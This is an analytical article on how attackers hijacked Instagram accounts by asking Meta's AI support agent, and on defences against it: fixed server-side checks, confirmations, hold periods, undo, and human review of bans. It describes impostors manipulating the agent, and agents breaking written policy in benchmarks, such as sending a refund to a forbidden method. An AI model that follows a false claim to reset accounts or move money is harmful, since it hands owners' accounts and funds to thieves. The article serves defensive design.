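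Of these companies, Verizon comes closest to bringing human staff back. It introduced longer hours for live phone support, live chat around the clock and a "Customer Champion" who follows a complex problem until it is resolved. CX Network's *Verizon bets on AI agents to transform CX* quotes Sowmyanarayan Sampath, the head of Verizon's consumer business, on the company's 400 new stores: "Everyone else is going the other way." But Verizon added these alongside an AI assistant, so they don't show that it replaced its support staff with AI, regretted it and hired them again.

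T-Mobile once promised callers that they would "never be forced to talk to a robot". More recently, its then chief executive, Mike Sievert, expected AI to lead to layoffs, mainly among offshore staff, according to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile rep urges kindness following new move*. After a Reddit user reported a survey question asking whether customers knew they had chatted with a virtual agent, T-Mobile told Android Authority that it keeps people on its social media support team, but did not explain the question.

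### Repair the check and keep the agent

Supporters of AI agents can argue that if the email check failed in the Instagram case and the AI agent worked, as Meta maintains, the company should repair the check and keep the agent. An ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent out the same links, and owners who lose their passwords would still need help without the agent.

The best part of this reply is that faults in code are easier to repair than faults in how staff work. When the fault is in the server's code, one correction protects every account. A company that finds its support staff accepting poor proof of ownership has to retrain all of them, and some will slip back into old habits. Meta closed the faulty route on the day it discovered the hijacks, and a large support department could hardly have changed its behaviour that quickly.

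But the reply also concedes that if the email check protected Instagram users, the agent's skill in conversation added nothing to their security, and a company can give the agent only as much power as its checks can safely contain. Meta's repair plan also doesn't explain how the company would notice the next failure sooner, even though much of the damage came from the slow discovery.

### One fault repeats for every caller

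The strongest objection to this view is that a flaw in a central system affects every request. Suppose 1,000 people work on a support line and one of them skips the identity check. An impostor whose calls go to random staff needs 1,000 calls on average to reach that person, and will probably attract attention along the way. If the server skips the check, the impostor succeeds on the first attempt, and so does everyone who follows the impostor's instructions, which is why the posts on Telegram were so dangerous.

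The number of hijacks is the number of successful attempts per day multiplied by the days until someone stops them. An agent that replies in seconds allows almost unlimited attempts, so the total depends mainly on how soon the company notices. According to the Maine Attorney General's listing, 44 days passed between the first breach and its discovery. Pixel Envy's *Meta Says A.I.-assisted Account Hijackings Began in April* rightly found that duration more notable than the number of accounts. If the instructions had spread widely in April instead of at the end of May, many more people could have lost their accounts through the same fault.

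Human staff can all make the same mistake too. If a screen wrongly shows all 1,000 of them that a caller's email address matches the one on file, most will probably approve the request. The objection therefore applies to web forms and badly written staff manuals as well as to AI agents. However, a staff member might find it strange that caller after caller supplies a new address, and tell a supervisor. It's uncertain how often staff would notice, but there is no such chance with an agent that simply passes the address to a server.

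Meta might answer that AI can detect account takeovers itself. When it launched the assistant, Meta described an early test in which another AI system prevented a takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta said a human reviewer might have found each change harmless. The Instagram hijackers also changed passwords, and on more than 3,500 accounts they changed the username, yet the hijacks continued for six weeks. Meta planned to deploy its new enforcement systems over several years, so this one may not have been running on Instagram at the time, but if it was, it missed a pattern very similar to the one Meta had publicized.

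A much simpler alarm might have worked. The recovery tool was supposed to send reset links only to addresses already on the account, so any link sent to another address was a sign of a fault. If Meta had counted links sent to other addresses independently of the faulty check and investigated the first one, it could have closed the route in April and protected nearly all the owners who later lost their accounts.

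## The case for fixed checks that the AI agent cannot waive

Many security engineers would keep the AI support agent but not let it decide who owns an account. The agent can work out what a customer wants and pass the request to ordinary program code, which decides whether the customer is entitled to it. This design goes further than repairing the one check that failed at Instagram. Its supporters assume that the model will eventually make a request it shouldn't, and they want that request to fail. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Reuters that the concern is the safeguards around what a company authorises AI to do, not necessarily AI itself, according to Khaleej Times.

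### A deputy with too many rights

A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person making a request and uses them on that person's behalf without checking whether the person has them too. The tools behind Meta's assistant could send an Instagram user a reset link for someone else's account, which users cannot do themselves.

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that the security site The CyberSec Guru called the hijacks a textbook example of a confused deputy. The label fits even if Meta is right that its model worked properly, because a deputy can go wrong without anyone tricking it, simply by using its own permissions for whoever asks.

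Ordinary software can also be a confused deputy, and programmers know to fix this by checking the rights of the person asking instead of the rights of the program. A language model can't reliably do this check itself. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares prompt injection with the older SQL injection attack.

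In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the command in advance and leaving a slot for the user's text, which the database will never treat as a command. A language model has no such slot. It receives the company's instruction ("never change an email address without a code") and the customer's message ("your colleague already checked my code") as one run of text, and predicts the next word or part of a word from all of it. Training can make the model more likely to follow the company's instructions, but it can't guarantee that. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem properly, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

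Account support has another problem that better separation of instructions from data wouldn't solve, because customers are supposed to give the agent instructions. An impostor can write "I'm the owner and I've lost my old email" without hiding a command, and nothing in the wording distinguishes this false claim from a true one.

David C suggests judging the danger of an AI system by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. Few companies would let an anonymous visitor call a function that changes the email address on any account. On this view, they shouldn't let an agent call it for that visitor either, unless something outside the model checks the request. He also cites a rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, which for a logged-out stranger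 are almost none.

### How the checks fit together

When a customer logs in or completes a recovery check, the server writes the account number into the session, its own record of that visit. The model may read the number but cannot change it, so a customer can't get into another person's account by typing that person's username. *Agenra* (2026) describes a similar research system. Its agent can propose actions but cannot alter the policy or issue approvals, and a separate program called a reference monitor checks each proposal before anything runs.

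The server then compares every tool call with the session. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated shop. The agent can open an order only if the record of the conversation shows that it looked up the customer and found a match, and only if that customer owns the order. When a customer asked to return a camera, an agent without such a rule opened the order before establishing who was asking. This happened even with a second language model supervising the agent, which is a reason to put the rule in code.

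Permission for one action should not carry over to another. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a design in which the server issues a token that works only for a particular action on a particular resource, in one session, for a limited time and number of uses. The server also considers where the details of a request came from, so it can allow a payment that the user requested but refuse a recipient whose name came from a document the agent read. It also refuses any permission that would form a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in that session. In account support, an obvious combination to forbid is changing an account's email address and then resetting its password.

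Not every action deserves the same scrutiny. A platform might rank them by the harm a mistake would do, roughly like this:

| Action | What the server requires |
|---|---|
| Explain a rule or take a scam report | Nothing |
| Change the language or privacy settings | A logged-in session |
| Reset a password | A code from a contact point already on file |
| Change an email address or phone number | A logged-in session and confirmation at the old contact point |
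| Switch off 2FA for someone who cannot log in | The agent has no tool for this |

The confirmation in the fourth row is the safeguard that The Decoder found missing at Instagram. The Decoder suggested sending a message to the original email address or a notification to a device the company had already verified. Each confirmation should also work only once. In the system that *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes, any call that needs approval must carry an unused confirmation, so that a customer's "yes" to one change cannot authorise a second.

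The last row is the bluntest and probably the safest. It puts the same kind of limit on the AI agent that Microsoft puts on its human support staff.

### One email change, from request to record

Suppose Ana is logged in and wants to replace an old work address with a new one.

1. Ana tells the agent the new address. The session already holds her account number.
2. The model picks the email-change tool and fills in the new address. It doesn't fill in the account, because the server takes that from the session.
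3. The server finds the action in its ranking, sees that no confirmation exists yet, and refuses. The model tells Ana that she needs to confirm the change.
4. The server sends a code to the old address, which it looks up in the account's record. The message includes the new address, so Ana can see what she is approving.
5. Ana types the code into a separate box that goes straight to the server. The server stores a confirmation that is valid for ten minutes and only for this address.
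6. The model repeats its request. The server matches it with the session and the confirmation, then marks the confirmation as used.
7. The server checks that Ana can read mail at the new address, makes the change and notifies the old address.

A logged-out stranger who gives Ana's username cannot use the agent to change her account, because the session contains no account for the tool to act on. Even if the stranger convinces the model and it sends the request repeatedly, the server will reject it every time. David C recommends logging failed tool calls like these, since attackers usually need several tries to refine a method and the early failures can reveal the attack.

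These steps can still give the wrong result. A thief holding Ana's unlocked phone, with the mailbox open, passes every step, which is one reason some companies add a hold period. Ana herself cannot get past step 4 if she left the job last month and her employer closed the old mailbox.

### How reliably agents follow written rules

The alternative to fixed checks is to write the rules into the agent's instructions and trust it to follow them. Researchers have measured how well this works, mostly in simulated customer service.

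*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. One language model plays the customer, and the agent under test responds using tools and a written policy. Under the shop's policy, the agent must authenticate every customer by email address, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. It must refuse requests about other people's accounts and get an explicit "yes" before changing the database. It may transfer the customer to a human only when its own actions cannot resolve the request. A program marks the test by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

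OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in that first test, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When the researchers removed the policy from its instructions, its score on the shop tasks fell by only about 4 points, so it had apparently been relying largely on common sense. Common sense may be enough for returning a water bottle, but it's a poor substitute for a rule about who may change an email address, because the helpful response and the safe one often differ.

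An average also hides how consistent an agent is, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate trials. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The researchers then average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75%. For pass^4, there are 15 ways to choose four of its successes and 70 ways to choose any four trials, which gives 21%. GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was below 25%.

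*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to take steps, such as switching off airplane mode. The best launch score the paper highlights was 49%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A harder successor, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026), simulates a bank whose rules, including its identity checks, are scattered across 698 documents. An agent has to find the right documents before it can act.

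| Tasks | Number | Best score at launch | More recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 115 | 61% | Routinely above 80% |
| Airline | 50 | 35% | Routinely above 80% |
| Telecom | 114 | 49% | Routinely above 80% |
| Bank | 97 | 25.5% | 51.3% |

The figures above 80% come from *τ-knowledge*, an update by Sierra, whose researchers built these benchmarks. It also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on the bank tasks, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. The 51.3% is the score of Qwen3.8 Max, which led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at the start of December 2026, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with Sierra's. Even so, the best score has roughly doubled in nine months, and anyone who argues for fixed checks by saying that models are hopeless at following policy will have to keep revising the argument.

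These scores need careful reading. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys. *J-tau* (2026) adds that some tasks remain invalid after revision and that the scoring flatters some models. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. An agent can also break a rule and still pass. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that processes a return without asking for confirmation may still leave the database in the correct state.

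For account security, the bigger problem is that most of these customers are honest. Shi and colleagues attribute only about 4% of failures on the bank tasks to agents that trusted the customer too much. In their example, the bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review, the customer claims that the bank has approved it, and many agents pay out. An impostor attempting account recovery hopes for a very similar mistake, which would presumably be much more common if more of the customers were lying. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a platform needs to know. Its tests flag an agent that opens an account given only a name, gives in to an emotional appeal or accepts a false claim of authority.

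### Why a small failure rate is not small enough

If an agent handles a task correctly 90% of the time and each trial is independent, its chance of getting eight in a row right is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

An AI agent that obeys a rule 99.9% of the time isn't reliable enough to protect accounts, because an impostor chooses how often to try. At that rate, the chance that the agent breaks the rule at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts. A limit on attempts per account wouldn't help if each attempt targeted a different account.

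The benchmark results suggest that the assumption of independence is wrong. If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance of passing each bank task and the trials were independent, it would pass about 2% of tasks four times in a row, but it passed 20.6%. So the model passes some tasks reliably and fails others nearly every time. An agent that keeps a rule 99.9% of the time may likewise keep it under almost any wording and break it regularly under a few. Someone trying requests at random might need more than 1,000 attempts to get the agent to break the rule, but anyone who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it.

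Weaknesses of this kind also occur outside simulations. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), published by the bug-bounty company Intigriti, reports flaws in how such agents authenticate customers.

### What changes when code enforces the policy

The tools in τ²-bench's simulated airline will run almost any request that has the right format. Under the policy, the agent must follow rules for cancelling and changing flights, but the software "does not check these for the agent." *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of failures on the airline tasks were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The agent then has no way of knowing that it made a mistake, and the customer doesn't find out until something goes missing.

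Kamath and colleagues moved the rules into code. Their system, Agent-C, checks each tool call as the model produces it, blocks any call that breaks a rule and makes the model try again. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a payment method other than the original and threatened to complain. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money there, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and escalated the case to a human.

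| Model | Followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed the task, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The 100% is unsurprising, since a program that blocks every violation of a rule will record none. The last column is more informative because it shows that the agents completed slightly more tasks with the checks than without them, even though strict checks could get in the way of honest customers. When a check blocks a call, the model has a chance to correct itself before making a wrong change to the database, which would usually cause the task to fail. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably break fewer rules without the checks, which would make the gain from Agent-C smaller.

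The checks can also be short and fast. In *LEANGUARD*, the whole policy for the simulated shop is 17 rules and 97 lines of code, which a person could review in an afternoon. The reference monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) made about 24,000 decisions a second on replayed recordings of requests. Speed is therefore a weak reason to leave out such a check, though a real platform's rules would be much longer than those of a simulated shop.

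### Where fixed checks fail

Instagram already had a fixed check that compared email addresses, but a bug let requests past it. Supporters of fixed checks can fairly reply that Meta had the right idea and built it badly. If every tool call has to pass through one gateway, engineers can test the check in a single piece of code and don't have to remember to add it to each path. But they still have to make sure that every path leads to the gateway, and Meta presumably didn't intend to leave a path unchecked.

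Mathematical proof doesn't remove this difficulty. *Agenra* uses a core whose functions carry proofs, but those proofs don't cover the software that translates the policy and connects the core to the tools. The system also doesn't reverse changes, so if the server approves a wrong one, it stands until someone finds it.

Even a check that always runs can require too little proof. The simulated shop accepts a name and a postcode as proof of identity, and a former partner or a neighbour would know both. Agent-C can guarantee that the agent always asks for them, but it can't control who knows the answers. According to The Decoder, The CyberSec Guru claims that some of the Instagram hijackers also got past an automated identity check. If that's true, the check was enforced, but the proof it accepted was too weak.

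The most serious drawback of fixed checks for account owners is lockout. Ana, whose employer closed her old mailbox, can still get back in if she has a saved recovery code or a trusted friend on file. If she has neither, she can't give the server any proof that an impostor couldn't also give. A fixed check will therefore refuse them both every time, and the agent can't make an exception for her, however plausible her story is. Under the τ-bench policy, the agent would then transfer her to a human, but the benchmark doesn't cover what that person should do.

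## The case for delays, notices and undo

Supporters of delays and undo start from cases like the thief with Ana's unlocked phone. They accept that some wrong changes will get past any check, so they want the owner to find out quickly and the company to be able to reverse the changes easily. The owner can help because she knows immediately whether she asked for a new email address, while the company has to infer it from codes and devices.

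*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often find it much easier to judge the result of an AI agent's action than to judge the proposal beforehand. Checking the result, which the paper calls "post-facto validation", is safe only if the person can undo the action or if someone has limited in advance how much harm it can do ("damage confinement"). For example, a user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but not want it to deal with their bank. Letting an agent control an account's email address is much more like letting it deal with the bank.

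### Notices and "this was not me" links

The easiest safeguard to add is a message to the account's current contact address when someone asks to change it. The message should give the new address and the time of the request, and include a link for the owner to use if they didn't make the request. The link contains a random code that the server creates for that one change. If the owner opens the link before the change takes effect, the server cancels the request. After that, opening the link restores the old address and locks the account until the owner sets a new password.

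A notice doesn't help an account owner who never reads it, perhaps because it went to a spam folder or to a ten-year-old mailbox they no longer check.

The undo link in a notice has to work after the change, when the owner may be unable to log in. That makes it another recovery method, and whoever opens it can take the account from the person now using it. The link should last more than a day, since the owner may be on holiday, but it should eventually expire so that someone who gets into an abandoned mailbox years later can't use it. Some email filters open links automatically to look for malware, so the server should wait for the owner to press a button before it reverses anything. Scammers also imitate these messages, because a frightened owner may well type a password into the page that opens.

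### Waiting periods at Google and Apple

Google and Apple delay some changes to give owners more time to react. Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed* explains the procedure for someone who can't log in. Google sends notices to the recovery phone and email and waits for a time that depends on its estimate of the risk. It cancels the request if the owner denies it or logs in as usual. Otherwise, if Google decides that the requester is the owner, it emails a reset link that works for seven days.

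Google's *Verify it’s you when you complete a sensitive action* covers risky actions attempted by someone who is already logged in, such as transferring a YouTube channel or forwarding Gmail to another address. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* covers cases where a thief has the phone and knows its passcode.

| Action | Delay | What ends or avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Google account recovery | 6 hours to 30 days | The owner denies the request or logs in |
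| New Google recovery phone | Up to 7 days | A trusted passkey or security key may shorten it |
| Sensitive action on Google | May be 7 days | Proof from a device or key registered at least 7 days ago |
| Apple recovery without the usual proofs | "Several days or more" | The owner signs in or uses a signed-in device |
| Change to Apple security settings on a protected iPhone | 1 hour | Arrival at a familiar place may end it early |

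On the iPhone, Apple requires the user to pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour, and pass the check again before changing the account password, the passcode or the list of trusted devices. An hour may be enough because people tend to notice quickly that their phone is gone and can then mark it as lost. By default this applies only away from familiar places such as home and work, so it does little to stop a thief in the same house unless the owner has chosen to require the delay everywhere. When a stranger attacks an account from another country, the owner has no missing phone to notice, which is a good reason for longer waits.

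Even a one-hour delay annoys people. The University System of New Hampshire's help desk warns in *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* that users may have to wait before routine steps such as signing out of an account, which makes it harder to fix their phones. The help desk found that removing a work account from Apple's Mail app also triggers the delay.

Google also uses an old-contact window, in which a change to the recovery details goes ahead but Google may still send codes to the old ones for seven days. Honest users don't have to wait for the change, and the codes help the owner of a hijacked account get back in. But the window doesn't stop the hijacker from using the account during those seven days.

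These safeguards also differ in what happens if the owner doesn't respond. In most hold periods, the change goes through. When Google detects a suspicious sign-in method, it disables the method, notifies the owner and deletes it unless the owner confirms it within 30 days. Deleting by default is safer, and it works because the owner can usually still log in some other way. If a company rejected account recovery requests whenever the owner didn't respond, it would lock out everyone who had lost their old phone number and mailbox.

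### What a hold period costs

Take the lenient check from the earlier example, which 940,500 genuine owners and 200 impostors pass. Suppose the platform now sends a notice and waits 72 hours before completing any recovery, and 85% of the targeted owners object in time. The number of hijacks left is

200 × (1 − 0.85) = 30

The strict check in the same example stopped 180 hijacks, slightly more than the 170 this hold prevents, but it also refused another 99,000 owners. The hold refuses none of them, though it makes all 940,500 genuine owners wait three days, delaying about 5,500 owners for each hijack it prevents. Most people could put up with the wait, but a shop that takes orders through Instagram messages might lose a weekend's trade.

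Most of the waiting protects nobody, because the account's owner made the request. Suppose software can flag risky requests by signs such as an unfamiliar device, an unfamiliar country or a new email address, and it flags 90% of impostors and 5% of owners. If the platform holds only flagged requests, 47,025 owners wait. The platform also holds requests from 180 impostors and stops 153 of them (85%). The other 27 get through because the owner missed the notice, and 20 more get through because the software didn't flag them.

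| Policy | Hijacks | Owners who wait three days | Owners waiting per hijack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 200 | 0 | None |
| Hold on every request | 30 | 940,500 | About 5,500 |
| Hold on risky requests | 47 | 47,025 | About 300 |

Extending the hold from risky requests to all requests would prevent 17 more hijacks and delay another 893,475 owners, or more than 52,000 owners for each additional hijack prevented. That seems very hard to justify for an ordinary social media account.

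The result depends on how well the software recognises impostors. If impostors learn to imitate the owner's usual device and country, and the software flags only half of them, 115 hijacks go through. The owners it flags are also unlikely to be a random 5%. Someone who has replaced a stolen phone and changed numbers looks a lot like an impostor, so the owners who have to wait are mostly people already in trouble.

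The 85% is just as uncertain, because it is an average and impostors choose their targets. The owner of an account dormant for ten years probably won't read the notice, and such accounts may well have the short usernames that hijackers want to sell. An impostor can also try the same owner repeatedly. If each notice has an independent 15% chance of going unseen, five attempts give the impostor a 56% chance of getting through. The platform should therefore block further requests for some time after an owner objects.

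A company can also learn from objections that something is wrong with its checks. Suppose hijackers were taking only 20 Instagram accounts a day in April 2026. With a 72-hour hold and the same reaction rate, Meta would soon have been receiving about 17 objections a day, all about reset links sent to unfamiliar addresses. It might then have found the bug within a week.

### The US rules for phone numbers

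In a SIM swap, an impostor persuades a phone company to move a customer's number to a SIM in the impostor's phone, which then receives the customer's login codes. *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud*, a set of rules the US Federal Communications Commission adopted in November 2023, requires phone companies to notify the customer before they make the change, since a text message sent afterwards would go to the impostor. If the customer's phone is lost or stolen, the company can send the notice to an email address or a backup number.

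The FCC also considered requiring a 24-hour delay for SIM changes but decided against it. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, had argued that a delay would leave someone with a broken phone unable to rely on it for a full day, even to call for help in an emergency. The FCC noted that customers regularly make legitimate SIM changes, and expected better identity checks, notices and prompt repair of fraudulent changes to be enough. It still lets companies delay a change when they consider this necessary to prevent fraud. The invented example also supports delaying only risky requests.

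But without a delay, the notice gives the customer very little time to react. The phone company may make the change as soon as it has sent the message, and a thief who controls the number can request a login code from a bank within minutes. Customers who want more protection can use a free account lock, which blocks SIM changes until they remove it. The rules require companies to offer this lock, but the FCC chose not to make it the default, partly because prepaid customers can be hard to identify when they want to unlock their accounts. A company may lock an account itself if it sees a high risk of fraud, but it must tell the customer and keep the lock only while that risk is evident. Without these limits, companies could use locks to stop customers from moving to a competitor.

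AT&T objected that customers would get used to the notices and ignore a real warning. The FCC replied that it saw no evidence that people change SIMs often enough for that to happen, which seems right. The objection would be stronger against a platform that sends an alert at every login.

The rules have taken three years to come into force. In July 2024 the FCC waived the original deadline until the White House budget office finished reviewing the paperwork the rules require, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). The National Law Review's *FCC SIM Swap and Port-Out Fraud Compliance Deadline Set for Dec. 17* reports that the FCC announced on 17 November 2026 that companies must comply by 17 December.

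It is therefore too early to know how well notices work under these rules. The phone companies will have to record how many fraudulent SIM changes succeed and how long they take on average to fix one, which is the evidence this debate needs. But the FCC does not require them to report those figures regularly, so outsiders may not see them.

### Restoring the earlier settings

An owner who objects after a change takes effect needs the company to reverse it. Patil and colleagues point out that this is easiest for whoever controls the underlying data. A database can be restored to an earlier state if that state was saved, while a program that works through another company's email service may have to copy a message before deleting it to be able to restore it. Account platforms can reverse changes more easily because they keep contact points, usernames and 2FA settings in their own databases.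 Saving the old values takes little storage when they are only a few lines of text.

Suppose a hijacker replaces Ana's email address, resets her password, adds a phone for 2FA and changes her username. Ana proves four days later that the account is hers. The server could then do the following:

1. It freezes the account and logs out every device, so that the hijacker cannot interfere with the repair.
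2. It cancels all reset links and login codes, and removes any recovery contacts that the hijacker added.
3. It restores the email address, phone number and 2FA settings from before the first wrong change.
4. It sends a password reset link to the restored email address.
5. It shows Ana what else has changed since then and lets her decide what to keep.

The server has to restore the contact points and 2FA settings together, because Ana would still be locked out if it restored her email address but left the hijacker's phone as the second factor. Programmers call this atomicity, which means that either every step in a group takes effect or the system returns to its earlier state. Patil and colleagues recommend offering it for agents' actions. They also suggest saving checkpoints for groups of actions, since keeping a copy of the whole system after every action would take a lot of resources.

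Ana needs to review the other changes because fully restoring the old state would also erase her own recent edits. If a family or business shares the account, someone may have kept posting without knowing about the hijack. Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback comes late, more changes accumulate on top of the mistake. Storing old settings also reduces users' privacy, because the company has to keep old phone numbers and addresses that they may have wanted it to delete.

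*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls for "rollback infrastructure", which includes a mechanism for undoing an agent's actions and an interface where people can use it or request an undo. A company could easily build the mechanism and neglect the interface. An undo button in the account settings is no use to Ana while she can't log in. A button that works without a login needs its own identity check, or impostors will use it to reverse changes that the owners made. The paper raises a similar question about how people who receive reports of incidents involving agents could handle a flood of false ones.

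### Losses that undo cannot repair

Restoring Ana's settings doesn't make her messages private again or recover lost money. If the stranger asked her friends for an urgent loan and one of them sent it, the money is now in a bank account that the platform doesn't control.

If a hijacker sells Ana's username, restoring her settings does not bring it back, because the name now belongs to another account. The platform can take it from the new holder, but that person may have paid for it without knowing it was stolen, and the hijacker keeps the money.

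Damage confinement is meant for actions like these. Patil and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent read email but not send it. After a change of contact point, a platform could likewise let the user log in and post but block payments, username changes and downloads of the message archive for a week. If the username had already changed, the platform could reserve the old one for a month, so the hijacker would have nothing to deliver to a buyer. Google's seven-day block on sensitive actions works similarly. However, a hijacker can wait out the week and carry on if the owner still hasn't noticed.

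Messages are harder to protect like this, because people who have just recovered an account expect to read them. Delaying the recovery itself protects messages better, since it gives the owner time to object before a stranger gets in. For a changed profile picture, undo is enough and a three-day wait would be excessive.

### When the impostor controls the old contact point

Notices, undo links and old-contact windows depend on the owner still controlling the old contact point. If an impostor breaks into Ana's mailbox before trying to take her Instagram account, the warning goes to the impostor, who can delete it.

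The same safeguards can also work against Ana. When she recovers the account and replaces the compromised email address with a safe one, the platform sends a notice to the old address. The impostor can then press "this was not me" and undo her repair. A longer undo window gives both Ana and the impostor more time to reverse each other's changes. The Microsoft user whose account kept the hacker's email address for another month had a version of this problem.

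Apple tells owners of compromised accounts to confirm with their email provider and phone company that they control every email address and phone number on file, and that nobody has set up forwarding of their text messages. This is sound advice, but many owners wouldn't think to ask about forwarding.

Sometimes a partner or relative has access to the old email address or phone number. US law requires phone companies to separate a domestic abuse survivor's line from a shared account when the survivor asks, and the FCC lets that law override its notice rule where the two conflict. A social media company would have much more trouble recognising such a case, and an abusive partner could learn from an automatic warning sent to a shared email address that the survivor is trying to leave.

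Sending notices to every address on file, as the NIST rules require, makes the owner more likely to receive at least one. It can also produce conflicting answers if the owner objects from the phone and the impostor approves from the mailbox.

The cancellation rules at Apple and Google have a similar weakness. Apple cancels a recovery request if it detects activity from a device that is already signed in, and tells people to turn such devices off while they wait. An owner can't turn off an iPad that a thief is using, so the thief could presumably cancel the owner's request by continuing to use it. Google treats a successful login during the delay as a sign that the request came from a hijacker, but a hijacker who has set a new password can log in too. Google may well look at other evidence before it cancels. If that evidence is also inconclusive, the company can limit further harm by freezing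 the account for both claimants. Someone still has to examine the account's history and decide who gets it back.

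## The case for a human reviewer whom users can reach

When the evidence conflicts, many users and digital rights groups want the decision made by a person who can restore the account and whom the owner can reach. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's moderation, wants human review at least for difficult cases. Most of the evidence for this view comes from mistaken bans, where the company usually knows who owns the account and claims that the owner broke a rule, so the appeal depends on what the account did. But a hijacking can also lead to a ban, if the hijacker breaks the platform's rules while the owner is locked out.

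### Bans that Meta did not explain

In March 2026, Meta notified Camille Hanson that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception, but *Instagram: Meta's AI deletes accounts and appeals go nowhere* (Notebookcheck, 2026) reports that it never told her which post was the problem. A week after she appealed, Meta refused and told her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not request another review. The New York Times reported her case on 21 July, and *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (The Next Web, 2026) summarises it.

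The Times also reported on Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY. Its yearly celebration of the end of slavery in the United States is one of Brooklyn's largest, according to FACT's *First Amendment Friday*. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. The hackers presumably posted whatever triggered the ban, and a reviewer could have checked this by comparing the time of the post with the login history.

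Other journalists have had similar results. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025) describes how a San Francisco television station got Meta to restore the accounts of a children's gym after appeals had failed. Meta had also taken down the owner's personal account and his dog's Instagram page.

These cases can't show how often Meta bans people by mistake, because journalists pick the clearest examples and people who did break the rules have reason to deny it. But when Meta restores an account soon after a reporter calls, it probably relies on evidence it already had, which suggests that nobody with the power to act had looked at that evidence properly.

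Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that the company's new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. Both points are about the original bans, so they don't explain why the appeals failed. Even a more accurate tool will ban some people wrongly.

### Whether people still decide appeals

Meta promised in March 2026 that people would keep "a key role" in appeals, but many banned users believe that no person looked at theirs. One reader told AARP, the US organisation for older people, that Meta rejected an appeal within minutes. Other users reported refusals within moments, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). A person could hardly have read those appeals carefully in that time.

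According to The Next Web, Meta announced in March that it would let AI handle these appeals, but Meta didn't say that in its own post. Still, people could keep their role by writing the policy and checking a sample of refusals while software decides each case. Meta didn't give the share of appeals that a person reads in the post.

Firmer evidence comes from a different kind of case, in which someone used AI to manipulate a television interview and ridicule the woman interviewed, a volunteer who taught menstrual health. The Oversight Board found that Meta automatically closed both a report about the video and the appeal that followed, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are consistently and fundamentally inadequate*. Meta removed the video only after the Board intervened. The case shows that some appeals to Meta end without a human decision, but because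 it concerned another person's post, it doesn't show that this happens to appeals against bans.

Meta is also cutting back human moderation overall. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta has already replaced about half of it and aims to replace more than 90% by late 2026. These figures call for caution because they come from an AI-generated summary of press reports. Meta could move some moderators it no longer needs for routine checks to appeals, but The Next Web reports that it laid off staff who handled appeals.

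### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Board's decision of 4 June 2026 was its first about a whole account. The case was an odd test of mistaken bans, because the ban was right. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, a third directed a sexual slur at her, and two unrelated posts broke other rules. Meta permanently disabled the account in 2025 and later asked the Board for a review. The Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts.

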